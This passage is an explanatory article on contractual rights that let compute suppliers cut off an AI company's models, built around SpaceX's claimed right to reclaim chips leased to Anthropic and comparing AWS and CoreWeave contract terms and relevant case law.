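# Owner-held kill switches for commercial AI: contractual rights to shut down a model

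## The right SpaceX claimed over Anthropic's computing capacity

An owner-held kill switch is a private party's right to stop or curtail a company's artificial intelligence (AI), based on owning something the AI depends on. This is usually hardware, but it can also be shares in the company or another asset. The subject arose in May 2026, when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had just leased a data centre full of chips to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Musk wrote that SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

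Musk's claim concerned an agreement between two companies. It would work by taking machines away from a customer, regardless of how the AI on them tended to behave. Two other things go by similar names. One is governments' legal powers to order an AI system shut off. The other is the shutdown problem in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The problem is how to design a capable agent that neither resists nor seeks its own shutdown.

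### Weights, compute and leases

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Anthropic is a model provider, meaning it trains models and sells access to them. During training, which takes weeks or months, thousands of chips repeatedly run the model on huge amounts of text and other data, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce those errors. Running the finished model is called inference. When a customer sends Claude a question or a programming task, chips use the weights, which no longer change, to calculate a reply.

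Both jobs use much the same hardware, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do many simple calculations at once. The industry calls the capacity to do this work "compute", which includes power, cooling and networking as well as the chips. Compute is expensive and slow to build, so model providers rent much of it from compute suppliers, the companies that own or operate the chips and data centres. Under such a lease, the supplier keeps the machines and the customer pays to use them. The customer owns the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run the model elsewhere.

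SpaceX could "reclaim" its compute without moving any hardware, because the chips are already in its buildings and its staff could cut off Anthropic's access from there. It is uncertain whether SpaceX has the right to do this, on what grounds and how quickly. Here, a reclaim right means a compute supplier's right to take back leased capacity before the lease ends. Musk's version included a conduct trigger, a condition that lets one party act because of what the other party, or its AI, has done.

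### The deal of 6 May and Musk's reply

Anthropic announced on its website on 6 May 2026 that it was taking all of the capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, points out that the announcement did not include the price, the length or any terms for ending the deal.

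SpaceX gained ownership of Colossus 1 when it acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The data centre was built in 2024 to train Grok, xAI's assistant and a competitor of Claude. Grok never attracted enough use to fill it, according to Roytburg's *Fortune* article *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026). By May xAI had moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2, which left Colossus 1 free to let. Anthropic immediately used the new capacity to raise customers' usage limits for Claude, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. This suggests that a good part of the capacity went to inference.

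Musk wrote in a reply on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI does things that "harm humanity". Roytburg reported the reply on 7 May, describing it as a kill-switch clause, but cautioned that the clause was not in the formal press release and that it was unclear whether it was in the contract. Roytburg added that, if a court would enforce it, the clause gave Musk a powerful means of control over one of the three leading AI laboratories.

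Musk did not say who would decide that the AI had harmed humanity, by what standard, or whether SpaceX would have to warn Anthropic first. The phrase "reserves the right" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a party has written the right into the contract, but people also use it to signal that they are not giving up whatever rights they have, which may be none. The agreement may therefore contain a real harm clause, an ordinary exit clause that Musk was describing in moral language, or nothing that supports his claim.

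In practice, the decision to use the right would fall to Musk, SpaceX's chief executive and chairman. SpaceX told prospective investors that he controls the outcome of matters needing shareholder approval through a class of shares with ten votes each. Three months before the deal, Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" on X, but by May he was saying that nobody there had set off his "evil detector". Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of still existing in two years, and attributed the other 20% to Musk's history of changing his mind. Munster thought who ran the provision mattered more than the provision itself. That is a reasonable view, because a trigger as loose as "harm humanity" leaves much to the character of whoever holds the right.

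### The terms SpaceX disclosed

On 20 May, SpaceX published its Form S-1, the registration statement in which a company must describe its business before first selling shares to the public in the United States. The filing referred to "Cloud Services Agreements" with Anthropic, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced the same day. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online. Either party could terminate on 90 days' notice.

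Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts Anthropic's payments at nearly $45 billion over the full term. At $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX would receive $15 billion a year, well above the $3 billion to $4 billion that an analyst at New Street Research had estimated for *Fortune* two weeks earlier. Part of the difference is extra hardware. Verdict reported, from a post by Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that Anthropic had extended the deal to the second Memphis site after that estimate. SpaceX's final prospectus in June put the total at about 325,000 GPUs.

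Under the terms in the May filing, SpaceX already had a right to termination for convenience, meaning it could end the contract on notice without giving a reason. It could have told Anthropic to leave within three months, whether or not the AI had done harm.

In the last week of May, Musk described the deal in terms that did not match the filing. He called it "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter" in a post on X quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Musk wrote that SpaceX had requested the short term. He said SpaceX would not leave Anthropic hanging and would provide "a reasonable off-ramp", but might need the compute back at some point if supply got very tight. The Next Web treated this as a retreat from a three-year contract and calculated that six months at $1.25 billion a month would total at most $7.5 billion, compared with $45 billion for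 the full term.

Musk's 180 days and the filing's May 2029 can describe the same contract, the first as the shortest time it could last and the second as the longest. The final prospectus of 12 June added a condition that had been missing in May, allowing either party to give 90 days' notice "after the initial three-month period", which makes the minimum about 180 days. Read literally, Musk's sentence implies a minimum of about nine months, because the notice period begins after 180 days. But posts on X are often imprecise, and SpaceX is legally answerable to investors for the prospectus.

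Musk's reason for wanting the compute back had also changed, from harm to humanity on or about 6 May to SpaceX's own need for chips by the end of the month. In June, in posts collected in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk repeated the second reason and added that the deal might end or be renewed at a higher or lower price. Musk did not mention conduct in any of those posts. This makes it more plausible that the right Musk had in mind in early May was a general right to exit for any reason, including harm. The posts do not prove that the contract lacks a separate harm clause, because a contract can contain both.

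### The question from the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews registration statements before shares go on sale. McKenna and Usvyatsky (2026), in *Post-mortem*, counted four rounds of letters about SpaceX's statement, with 56 comments in the first round, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of offerings. On 29 May, SEC staff raised the Anthropic deal, noting the $1.25 billion a month, and wrote: "Please tell us what consideration you gave to filing this agreement."

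Filing an agreement here means attaching its text to the registration statement as an exhibit, where anyone can read it. The staff cited Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, the SEC rule on which contracts a company must attach. A contract made in the ordinary course of business is exempt unless it falls into one of four categories. The relevant category covers contracts on which the company's business is "substantially dependent".

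SpaceX replied through its lawyers on 1 June that the Anthropic agreements were ordinary-course contracts and fell into none of the four categories. Cape Fear Advisors set out SpaceX's reasons for saying that its business did not substantially depend on them. SpaceX said that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", because advanced AI compute was in short supply, or it could use the capacity for its own models. Either party could also terminate on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX said it could do so "without adverse contractual consequences". It said it had negotiated for the termination provision partly to have this flexibility.

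This letter is better evidence of what SpaceX could do to Anthropic than anything Musk posted, because it was a considered answer to a regulator. According to the letter, SpaceX could withdraw the compute for any reason, pay no contractual penalty and expect to find another customer quickly, so a threat to withdraw would be credible.

The letter also shows why Musk's claim is hard to check. SpaceX relied on the 90-day exit to keep the agreements out of the exhibit list, and only the agreements would show a harm clause in full.

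SpaceX did disclose a specific trigger in its other big compute contract, signed with Google on 5 June for $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported that Google may terminate if SpaceX fails to deliver access to the chips by 30 September. Cape Fear Advisors added that a month's grace follows the missed date, after which Google can either leave or take fewer chips at a lower fee. The SpaceX passage on Anthropic that Willison copied out gives the fee and then the 90 days' notice, with no such trigger.

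The comparison supports only a modest inference. The Google trigger could have cost SpaceX about $30 billion in expected revenue on a fixed date a few months away, so buyers of its shares clearly needed to know about it. A summary of commercial terms might leave out a clause on harm to humanity, because the clause would cover an unlikely event and would give SpaceX an option rather than threaten its income.

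### The longer terms of October

The agreements changed after SpaceX described them in June. In September, Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's registration statement. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report on the draft, put the value of the SpaceX deal at up to $84.5 billion and said it could still be ended with 90 days' notice. When Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, the value was up to $120.5 billion.

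Anthropic wrote in that filing that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX's AI subsidiary between May and October. The agreements now ran into 2029, with no month stated. The fee would reach about $3.1 billion a month, roughly two and a half times the June rate, once SpaceX had delivered all of the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. The cancellation terms had also changed. There were now "initial non-cancelable periods", ending in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another, after which either party could cancel on 90 days' written notice. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports that a further filing in November repeated these terms. Investors could see them when Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026).

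By then, each company depended heavily on the other. SpaceX's quarterly reports refer to a "Customer B" that supplied 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter and 34.5%, or about $5 billion, in the third. Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relayed the report and noted that Anthropic had overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest source of revenue. Anthropic disclosed $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the same quarter, without naming the supplier. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two figures but makes no identification beyond Bloomberg's. That caution is appropriate, although the figures match closely.

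These sums make it somewhat harder to accept what SpaceX told the SEC in June, that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity. At full delivery Anthropic's fees would be about $37 billion a year rather than $15 billion, and SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. The claim may still be true, because AI chips are in such short supply. But an owner will think hard before using a switch that would interrupt a third or more of its revenue, whether its reasons for using it are good or bad.

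### The dates

The table below lists the four public accounts of the exit. For the first three, the dates are counted from 3 May 2026, which Cape Fear Advisors gave as the signing date. If the period began on another day, such as the first delivery of chips, those dates would shift too.

| Account of the terms | First day for ordinary notice | Earliest end of the deal | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|
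| SpaceX's S-1, 20 May | Signing | About 1 August 2026 | Willison |
| Musk on X, late May, read word for word | About 30 October 2026 | About 28 January 2027 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | About 3 August 2026 | About 1 November 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic's S-1, 26 October: agreement locked until January | January 2027 | Between 1 April and 1 May 2027 | Cape Fear Advisors |
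| Anthropic's S-1, 26 October: agreement locked until March | March 2027 | Between 30 May and 29 June 2027 | Cape Fear Advisors |

The last two rows show ranges because Anthropic gave only the months in which the locked periods end, not the days. The rows also adopt Cape Fear Advisors' reading, under which neither party may send a notice until the locked period is over. On that reading, neither SpaceX nor Anthropic can yet give ordinary notice as of 6 December 2026.

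Anthropic's sentence can also be read as letting a party send notice during the locked period, as long as the cancellation takes effect afterwards. If so, the notice period for a notice sent on 6 December 2026 would end on 6 March 2027, late enough to end the agreement with the January date. The other agreement's locked period ends in March, and if it ends after the 6th, the cancellation would have to wait until then.

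The two readings differ by a month or more for each agreement, but on either one, if SpaceX decided on 6 December that Claude was harming humanity, it could not use the notice clause to take back any chips before March 2027. If the harm was real, it could continue for three months or more.

Once the ordinary exit is open, SpaceX can leave for any reason. The harm condition, if it exists, would therefore matter only if it let SpaceX leave in less than 90 days or during the months when the agreements are locked. In early May, under the terms in the first filing, it would have saved SpaceX at most 90 days. On 6 December it would save between three and nearly seven months, depending on the agreement and how it is read. The amendments that made the deal bigger and firmer also made the right Musk claimed more useful, for now, than it was when he claimed it.

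A "non-cancelable" contract may still contain such a trigger. Companies often use the word to mean that a party cannot end the contract without a reason. Such a contract can still allow termination for cause, which lets a party end it because the other side has broken it or a named event has occurred. It can also contain a suspension right, which lets a supplier interrupt the service, often at once, while the contract stays in force. Cloud computing suppliers commonly have both rights.

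### What is still unknown

To reclaim the compute immediately in December 2026, SpaceX would need a term of that kind, and the disclosed provisions on price, length and notice do not include one. It is unknown whether the agreements contain one elsewhere. They might contain a harm clause close to Musk's wording, a list of forbidden uses with a right to suspend a customer who breaks it, or neither. Most cloud suppliers impose such a list, and SpaceX could loosely describe the right to suspend as a right to reclaim the compute from an AI that does harm.

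The 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October filing do not resolve it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists contracts including financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, a chip lease, a credit agreement and two office leases, but no SpaceX agreement. Readers therefore have only a few sentences about the SpaceX contract, which is worth up to $120.5 billion.

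Publication might not have answered everything. Companies may black out parts of an exhibit that they treat as confidential and that are not material, and Rijo found large parts of Anthropic's commercial agreements blacked out, including prices and revenue targets. A supplier's right to switch off a customer's AI without notice would be hard to call immaterial to people buying that customer's shares, but the companies initially decide what is material.

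The answer may also have changed since May. In July Cape Fear Advisors predicted that SpaceX would have to disclose any material change to the Anthropic deal in one of the short public reports that US companies file when they sign, amend or end an important contract. The agreements then changed, more than doubling the monthly fee and pushing back the exit. SpaceX filed ten such reports between its prospectus and the end of October, but the only one to announce a new or amended contract concerned its merger with Cursor, which makes a programming tool. The public learned of the new Anthropic terms from Anthropic. The lack of a SpaceX report is consistent with the company's position in June that the agreements were made in the ordinary course of business, because such contracts are exempt from this reporting duty. On that view, the two companies could add or remove a harm clause without SpaceX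 having to report it.

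## Contract terms that let a supplier stop a customer's AI

The Anthropic agreements are secret, but other compute contracts are public and show what kinds of rights SpaceX could have. Cloud suppliers publish the standard terms they offer to anyone who opens an account. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, last updated its customer agreement on 1 June 2026. CoreWeave (2022), which rents out data centres full of GPUs, publishes a shorter set of terms.

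Large AI companies negotiate their own contracts, and a few of these are public because the supplier attached them to an SEC filing. They include CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, and its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, from May 2025. CoreWeave blacked out most of the notice periods in both but left the rights themselves readable. SpaceX has published only a summary of its lease with Google.

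Under the AWS and CoreWeave contracts, the customer owns the files it stores on the supplier's machines, including the weights if the customer is a model provider. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Google likewise keeps its AI models and data. So a supplier can stop the machines but gains no right to run the model for itself. The contracts differ in how long the customer has to copy its files out.

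### Termination for convenience

AWS may end its standard agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. It doesn't have to show that the customer did anything wrong, so the customer has nothing to disprove or fix and can only move its work elsewhere in time. For 30 days after the agreement ends, AWS promises not to delete the customer's files because of the termination, and the customer can retrieve them once it has paid its bills. By contrast, AWS normally gives at least 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important feature.

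Thirty days might be enough for a company with a few rented GPUs, but it would be very little for Google, which is leasing about 110,000 of them from SpaceX. Either party can terminate Google's lease on 90 days' notice, but only after 31 December 2026. If SpaceX gave notice on the first possible day, the lease would end around 1 April 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that this commits Google to about six months of full payments, or roughly $5.5 billion of the $30 billion headline figure. The same restriction prevents SpaceX from removing Google during those months just because it wants the chips back.

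The public parts of CoreWeave's two negotiated contracts give neither side a general right to terminate without cause. The OpenAI agreement runs until the orders placed under it expire or one party ends it for cause, so CoreWeave could not end it early just because it preferred another customer.

### Termination for cause

The usual ground for termination for cause is a material breach, a serious failure to do what the contract requires. Under the AWS agreement, the supplier must notify the customer of the breach and can terminate only if the customer has not fixed it within 30 days of the notice.

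Some termination rights do not depend on fault. Both negotiated CoreWeave contracts allow either party to terminate if the other enters bankruptcy proceedings. Under the Meta agreement, a party may also terminate if one of its direct competitors acquires the other party.

The supplier first decides whether a breach is material, but the customer can dispute that decision. Disputes with AWS's main US company would generally go to an arbitrator, while disputes with Meta or OpenAI would go to New York courts.

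Terminating for cause can cost a supplier much less than terminating for convenience. If CoreWeave ends the Meta agreement for cause, Meta must pay all remaining fees for the term, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by selling or reletting the servers reserved for Meta. SpaceX, by contrast, would lose Anthropic's fees if it used the 90-day exit. A supplier with a clause like the one in Meta's contract therefore has less reason to hesitate to terminate, and some reason to look for a breach.

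OpenAI negotiated more protective termination terms. If either party terminates for any reason, CoreWeave must keep the service running through a transition period while OpenAI continues to pay. The length of that period is redacted, and extra conditions apply if the termination was for unpaid bills. CoreWeave must also remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information from the servers before anyone else receives the machines.

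AWS's standard terms promise customers 30 days to retrieve their files, but not when AWS terminates for cause. A model provider that kept its only copy of the weights on AWS might then lose it. AWS makes customers responsible for backups, though, and any serious model provider would have them.

### Immediate suspension

AWS can act much faster by suspending the service. It may cut off access as soon as it notifies the customer if it "reasonably determine[s]" that use of the service poses a security risk to anyone, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or any third party to legal liability. It may also suspend the service over a material breach or an unpaid bill.

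These grounds are broad, and several use the word "could", so AWS can act before any damage occurs. It can suspend the whole account, part of it, or a single end user, and the customer still owes fees that accrue during the suspension. If the customer cannot remedy the problem, or has not done so within 30 days, AWS may terminate immediately. The files may remain in place during a suspension, but the customer may be unable to reach them.

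CoreWeave's right to suspend Meta is narrower. CoreWeave may limit the service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion", but only for emergency maintenance, to protect its own or its suppliers' systems, or because a court or government requires it. A separate term covers unpaid bills.

Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave may suspend service only in certain cases. It may do so under a court or law-enforcement order that expressly requires suspension, or under a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over it. It may also suspend for agreed maintenance, for events beyond its control such as natural disasters, and for undisputed bills that stay unpaid after notice. Harm to other people is not one of the exceptions. When CoreWeave suspends service, it must tell OpenAI what it knows, restore the service as soon as it can, and cooperate with reasonable requests if OpenAI wants to fight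 a court order.

### Breach of an acceptable use policy

Cloud suppliers' acceptable use policies typically forbid crime, hacking and spam. Under CoreWeave's standard terms, any violation of the policy is a breach. If the violation is material, CoreWeave may suspend the customer's reserved machines immediately and cancel the order from the end of that month. It recalculates the charge for time already used at its on-demand rates, which are normally higher, and refunds the rest of the price. The customer can then ask CoreWeave to delete the customer's data, which it does after a recovery period of up to 30 days.

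The supplier usually writes and enforces the policy. AWS may change its policies at any time by posting a new version, which takes effect at once. In principle, a supplier with that power could forbid a kind of AI training one day and suspend a customer for it the next. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave defines the policy as the version attached to the agreement, so a later change on CoreWeave's website should not bind OpenAI. Meta's contract refers to the policy on the website and also attaches the version current at the time, which leaves more room for argument about which version applies.

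Another, much more important protection for OpenAI is that CoreWeave may not terminate the contract because OpenAI or its users break the law or the acceptable use policy on CoreWeave's machines. CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, under which OpenAI must cover CoreWeave's costs from certain third-party claims. The contract's general cap on damages does not apply to the indemnity. CoreWeave can still terminate for other reasons, such as unpaid fees, but it cannot easily present the same misuse as some other breach, because the restriction overrides anything to the contrary in the agreement.

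CoreWeave, a supplier with a large data centre, agreed to be compensated for the consequences of its customer's misuse but gave up the power to stop it. One contract does not establish an industry norm, but after this one it is unsafe to assume that Anthropic's agreements contain the cloud supplier's usual right to switch off a customer who breaks the rules.

### Termination because of the law

A new statute, sanction or court order can make it illegal for a supplier to continue. AWS may terminate immediately "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". Because this includes requests, an official with no legal power to shut down an AI system could ask AWS to do it, and AWS would have a contractual right to agree. The customer would also lose the promised 30 days to retrieve its files, even if it had done nothing wrong.

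OpenAI's contract excludes informal pressure of this kind as grounds for interrupting service. CoreWeave may interrupt the service only when the order expressly requires it or the regulator's demand is legally binding, and only for as long as compliance requires. In both cases the government makes the first decision, but under AWS's terms the supplier can choose whether to go along with it.

### Capacity recall

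In a capacity recall, the supplier takes the machines back because it wants them for something else, regardless of how the customer has behaved. In its S-1, SpaceX told investors that its leasing arrangements still allowed "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives if needed" (quoted in *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute*, 2026). Musk later made the same point less formally, saying that SpaceX might need the compute back.

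SpaceX has not disclosed a special recall clause, but its right to terminate for convenience would have the same effect. SpaceX alone decides whether it is short of capacity, and the customer could contest only the dates. AWS could also terminate for convenience, with 30 days' notice. CoreWeave could not do this to OpenAI under the public terms.

The only special exit SpaceX disclosed in Google's lease, the one tied to late delivery of the chips, protects the customer instead.

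### A conduct trigger such as "harms humanity"

None of these contracts has a public term that depends on what an AI system does to humanity. The closest is AWS's right to suspend a customer whose use of the service puts a third party's security at risk or could make someone liable. Courts and insurers have long experience with security risk and liability. "Harm humanity" is a much vaguer standard, and it would apply to different cases. Some people might think an AI system harmed humanity if it lawfully put millions of people out of work, even if it created no security risk or legal claim, while a single fraud could create both without harming humanity.

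A workable conduct trigger would need to specify who decides that harm has occurred, on what evidence, and how quickly the supplier may act. If the supplier can decide alone and act without notice, the clause is close to a right to terminate immediately for convenience. If an outside expert or a court must decide first, the customer is better protected, but the AI keeps running in the meantime. The contract should also state whether the customer can regain the capacity by fixing the problem, and whether it may export its model weights.

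Even with a well-drafted clause, a supplier would have trouble getting evidence of a breach. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute suppliers could help governments enforce AI rules, partly by restricting access for customers who break them. They found that a supplier could probably use billing and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the job has used. It could not check finer details, such as which data went into the training, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

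A contract can bar a supplier from looking at a customer's data. CoreWeave promised not to look at OpenAI's data except where the law requires it, and has no right to examine the data for legal problems. Its standard terms, by contrast, let it read a customer's information to investigate suspected violations. A supplier bound by terms like those in OpenAI's contract would probably learn about harmful AI from a victim, a journalist or the customer itself.

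### The terms compared

| Term | What sets it off | Who decides | How fast | What the customer can do | Data and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | Nothing in particular | Supplier | 30 days at AWS; 90 days under Google's lease, from January 2027 | Move elsewhere | AWS allows 30 days to retrieve files; Google keeps its models and data |
| Termination for cause | Uncured material breach, or a named event such as bankruptcy | Supplier first; arbitrator or court if disputed | After 30 days to cure at AWS; OpenAI then gets a transition period | Cure the breach or dispute it | No promised retrieval period at AWS |
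| Immediate suspension | Security risk, possible liability, breach or unpaid bills at AWS; a short fixed list for OpenAI | Supplier | At once | Remove the cause | Files may stay in place but out of reach |
| Breach of acceptable use policy | Forbidden use by the customer or its users | Supplier | At once on CoreWeave's standard terms; no shutdown right against OpenAI | Stop the use or block the user | Up to 30 days' recovery at CoreWeave before deletion |
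| Termination because of the law | A legal duty, or at AWS a government request | Government, though AWS may choose to grant a request | At once | Challenge the order or the supplier's decision | No promised retrieval period at AWS |
| Capacity recall | Supplier wants the chips for itself | Supplier | 90 days at SpaceX, once any locked period is over | Move elsewhere | As for convenience |
| Conduct trigger | Harm done by the AI | Whoever the contract names | Depends on the clause | Dispute the harm, if the clause allows it | Depends on the clause |

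### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft is one large supplier that has withdrawn services because of a customer's conduct. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud for mass surveillance. The reporters alleged that the unit stored recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, largely in a data centre in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told them that the military had used the recordings in preparing airstrikes.

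In May 2025, after reviewing its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It opened a new review after the August report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of that report, about the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

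Smith said the reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, and did not open the customer's files. Smith also acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The case therefore supports Heim and colleagues' point about evidence. A supplier can see that a customer is storing a lot of data and using AI services, but it may need someone else to say what the data is.

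Microsoft disabled some of the unit's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, citing terms of service that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It did not cut off the Israeli military as a whole, and Smith said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. In the table's terms, Microsoft enforced an acceptable use policy by disabling only certain services.

Microsoft announced the suspension seven weeks after the report, although contracts can allow immediate suspension. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on AWS. If so, the surveillance may have continued after Microsoft ended its own part in it. The customer was also a government body using cloud services, and there are no public reports of a supplier taking back a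 leading AI company's compute in the same way.

### A crime committed by someone else

Suppose a criminal uses a model provider's chatbot to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The provider had banned such use and tested its safeguards, and it closed the criminal's account as soon as it found out. The supplier that rents chips to the provider now wants to shut the model down.

Under standard cloud terms, a model provider may be in breach because of what its users do, even if it did nothing wrong itself. An AWS customer must ensure that its end users obey the law and is responsible for their use of the service. CoreWeave's standard terms likewise make a customer responsible for what its own customers do. If AWS moved to terminate for cause, the model provider could probably cure the breach within the 30-day cure period by closing the offending user's account.

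AWS would have a better case for suspension, which does not require a breach. During the attack, it could reasonably conclude that the use of its service threatened a third party's security. That argument would weaken once the account was closed, unless other criminals could easily do the same thing. AWS could also suspend only the criminal, but it would probably need the model provider's help to identify that user's traffic.

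The negotiated contracts give the supplier much less power. If the model provider had Meta's terms, CoreWeave could suspend its service over the hospital attack only if a government or court required it, because the attack did not endanger CoreWeave's own systems. CoreWeave could allege a breach of the acceptable use policy, but would then have to give the provider notice and time to fix the breach. With OpenAI's terms, CoreWeave could not suspend or terminate the service because of the crime. It could claim whatever the indemnity covers, but would otherwise have to wait for a binding order.

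A supplier with the right to terminate for convenience could use it regardless of who was to blame, but termination would take 30 days at AWS and 90 days under Google's lease. It would also cut off every innocent user of the model on those machines. A "harms humanity" clause should not apply to an attack on one hospital, but a supplier with the sole right to interpret the clause might decide otherwise.

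## When a court would uphold or block a private shutdown

A supplier does not need a court's permission to switch off its own machines. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, Anthropic would have to sue to challenge the shutdown. A judge would decide whether the contract allowed it. If it did not, the judge would decide whether to order the machines back on or limit Anthropic to money damages.

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and the few disclosed sentences of the SpaceX agreements do not name the state whose law applies. New York law is a reasonable guide because many large companies choose it. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, differs on one important point, the duty of good faith.

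### Whether a post on X can be a contract term

Large commercial contracts nearly always contain a merger clause, which makes the signed document the parties' entire agreement and stops either side from relying on promises made earlier in emails or meetings. Even without one, judges usually refuse to let an earlier statement contradict a complete written contract. In the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Clayton X-Ray v. Professional Systems* (1991), for example, a computer supplier's proposal, sent before the final contract, let the customer cancel if the system failed certain approval steps. The trial judge excluded the proposal when the customer tried to use it, and the appeals court let that ruling stand because the customer had never cancelled.

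Musk's post came about three days after the reported signing date, so it could change the contract only as a modification, which both sides must agree to. Anthropic has not publicly accepted the right Musk announced, and Musk, as SpaceX's chief executive, cannot consent on Anthropic's behalf. Many contracts also require a signed document for any change, and a New York statute generally makes that requirement enforceable. Courts have sometimes accepted emails as signed documents, so the informality of a post on X would not by itself disqualify it.

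The two companies have since amended their agreements. If the amendments include a new merger clause, it excludes Musk's post along with other earlier statements. If they include a harm condition, SpaceX can rely on that instead of the post.

If the contract has an ambiguous clause about harmful use, SpaceX might still offer the post as evidence of how it understood the clause, though judges give little weight to how a party describes its own rights after signing. Musk's posts might be more useful to Anthropic. He wrote later in May that SpaceX might need the compute back, which would help Anthropic argue that SpaceX's real reason for a shutdown announced for humanity's sake was to recover that compute.

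### Whether "harm humanity" is definite enough

Even if the phrase is in the contract, a court will not enforce a term if it cannot tell what the parties agreed to or whether someone has broken it. Judges are reluctant to find a term that vague, especially when both companies have been performing the contract for months. The price, length and capacity of the lease are clear, so a harm clause too vague to enforce would probably not void the whole contract. The judge would more likely ignore that clause, leaving SpaceX with its ordinary right to end the lease.

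Before ruling the clause too vague to enforce, the judge would try to interpret it, using the ordinary meaning of the words and perhaps the negotiating drafts. If Claude helped someone release a virus that killed thousands of people in many countries, almost any reading would cover it. It would be much harder to decide whether the clause covered mass unemployment caused by lawful use of AI, and the companies would probably spend months arguing about it through economists. The same clause could therefore be definite enough to enforce after one event but not after another.

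### Good faith when the supplier decides

A supplier can avoid much of this argument with a clause that applies when the supplier "determines" that the AI harms humanity. The judge would then look mainly at how the supplier made its decision. New York law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, which bars a party from using its discretion arbitrarily or irrationally.

New York's highest court applied that duty in *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995). The testing company, which administered the SAT college-admissions exam, had reserved the right to cancel any score whose validity it had reason to question. It questioned a student's score after finding a large improvement and mismatched handwriting, and did not seriously consider his evidence that he had taken the test himself. The court held that the company had to consider the evidence in good faith, but did not order it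 to release the score.

By that standard, SpaceX might not have to prove that Claude had harmed humanity, but it would have to consider Anthropic's side honestly. If Musk ordered a shutdown an hour after reading a news story, Anthropic would have a decent case. Its case would be weaker if SpaceX's engineers had investigated, written to Anthropic and read the reply.

The duty of good faith does not usually override a clear right to end a contract for any reason, so once the 90-day exit is available, SpaceX could probably use it simply because Musk had turned against Anthropic again. A clause that gives the supplier "sole and absolute discretion" also leaves a judge less to review. Texas courts do not imply a general duty of good faith in ordinary commercial contracts, so if Texas law applies, Anthropic might have to rely entirely on the contract's wording.

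### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

The closest court decision on a cloud supplier's shutdown concerns Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Parler had run on Amazon Web Services (AWS) since 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend service the following night because Parler was not controlling violent posts. Parler went offline that night and sued AWS on 11 January.

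Parler asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would make AWS restore the service until the court could decide the whole case. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Under the usual federal test, Parler had to show that:

- it was likely to win the case;
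- it was likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair, without the order;
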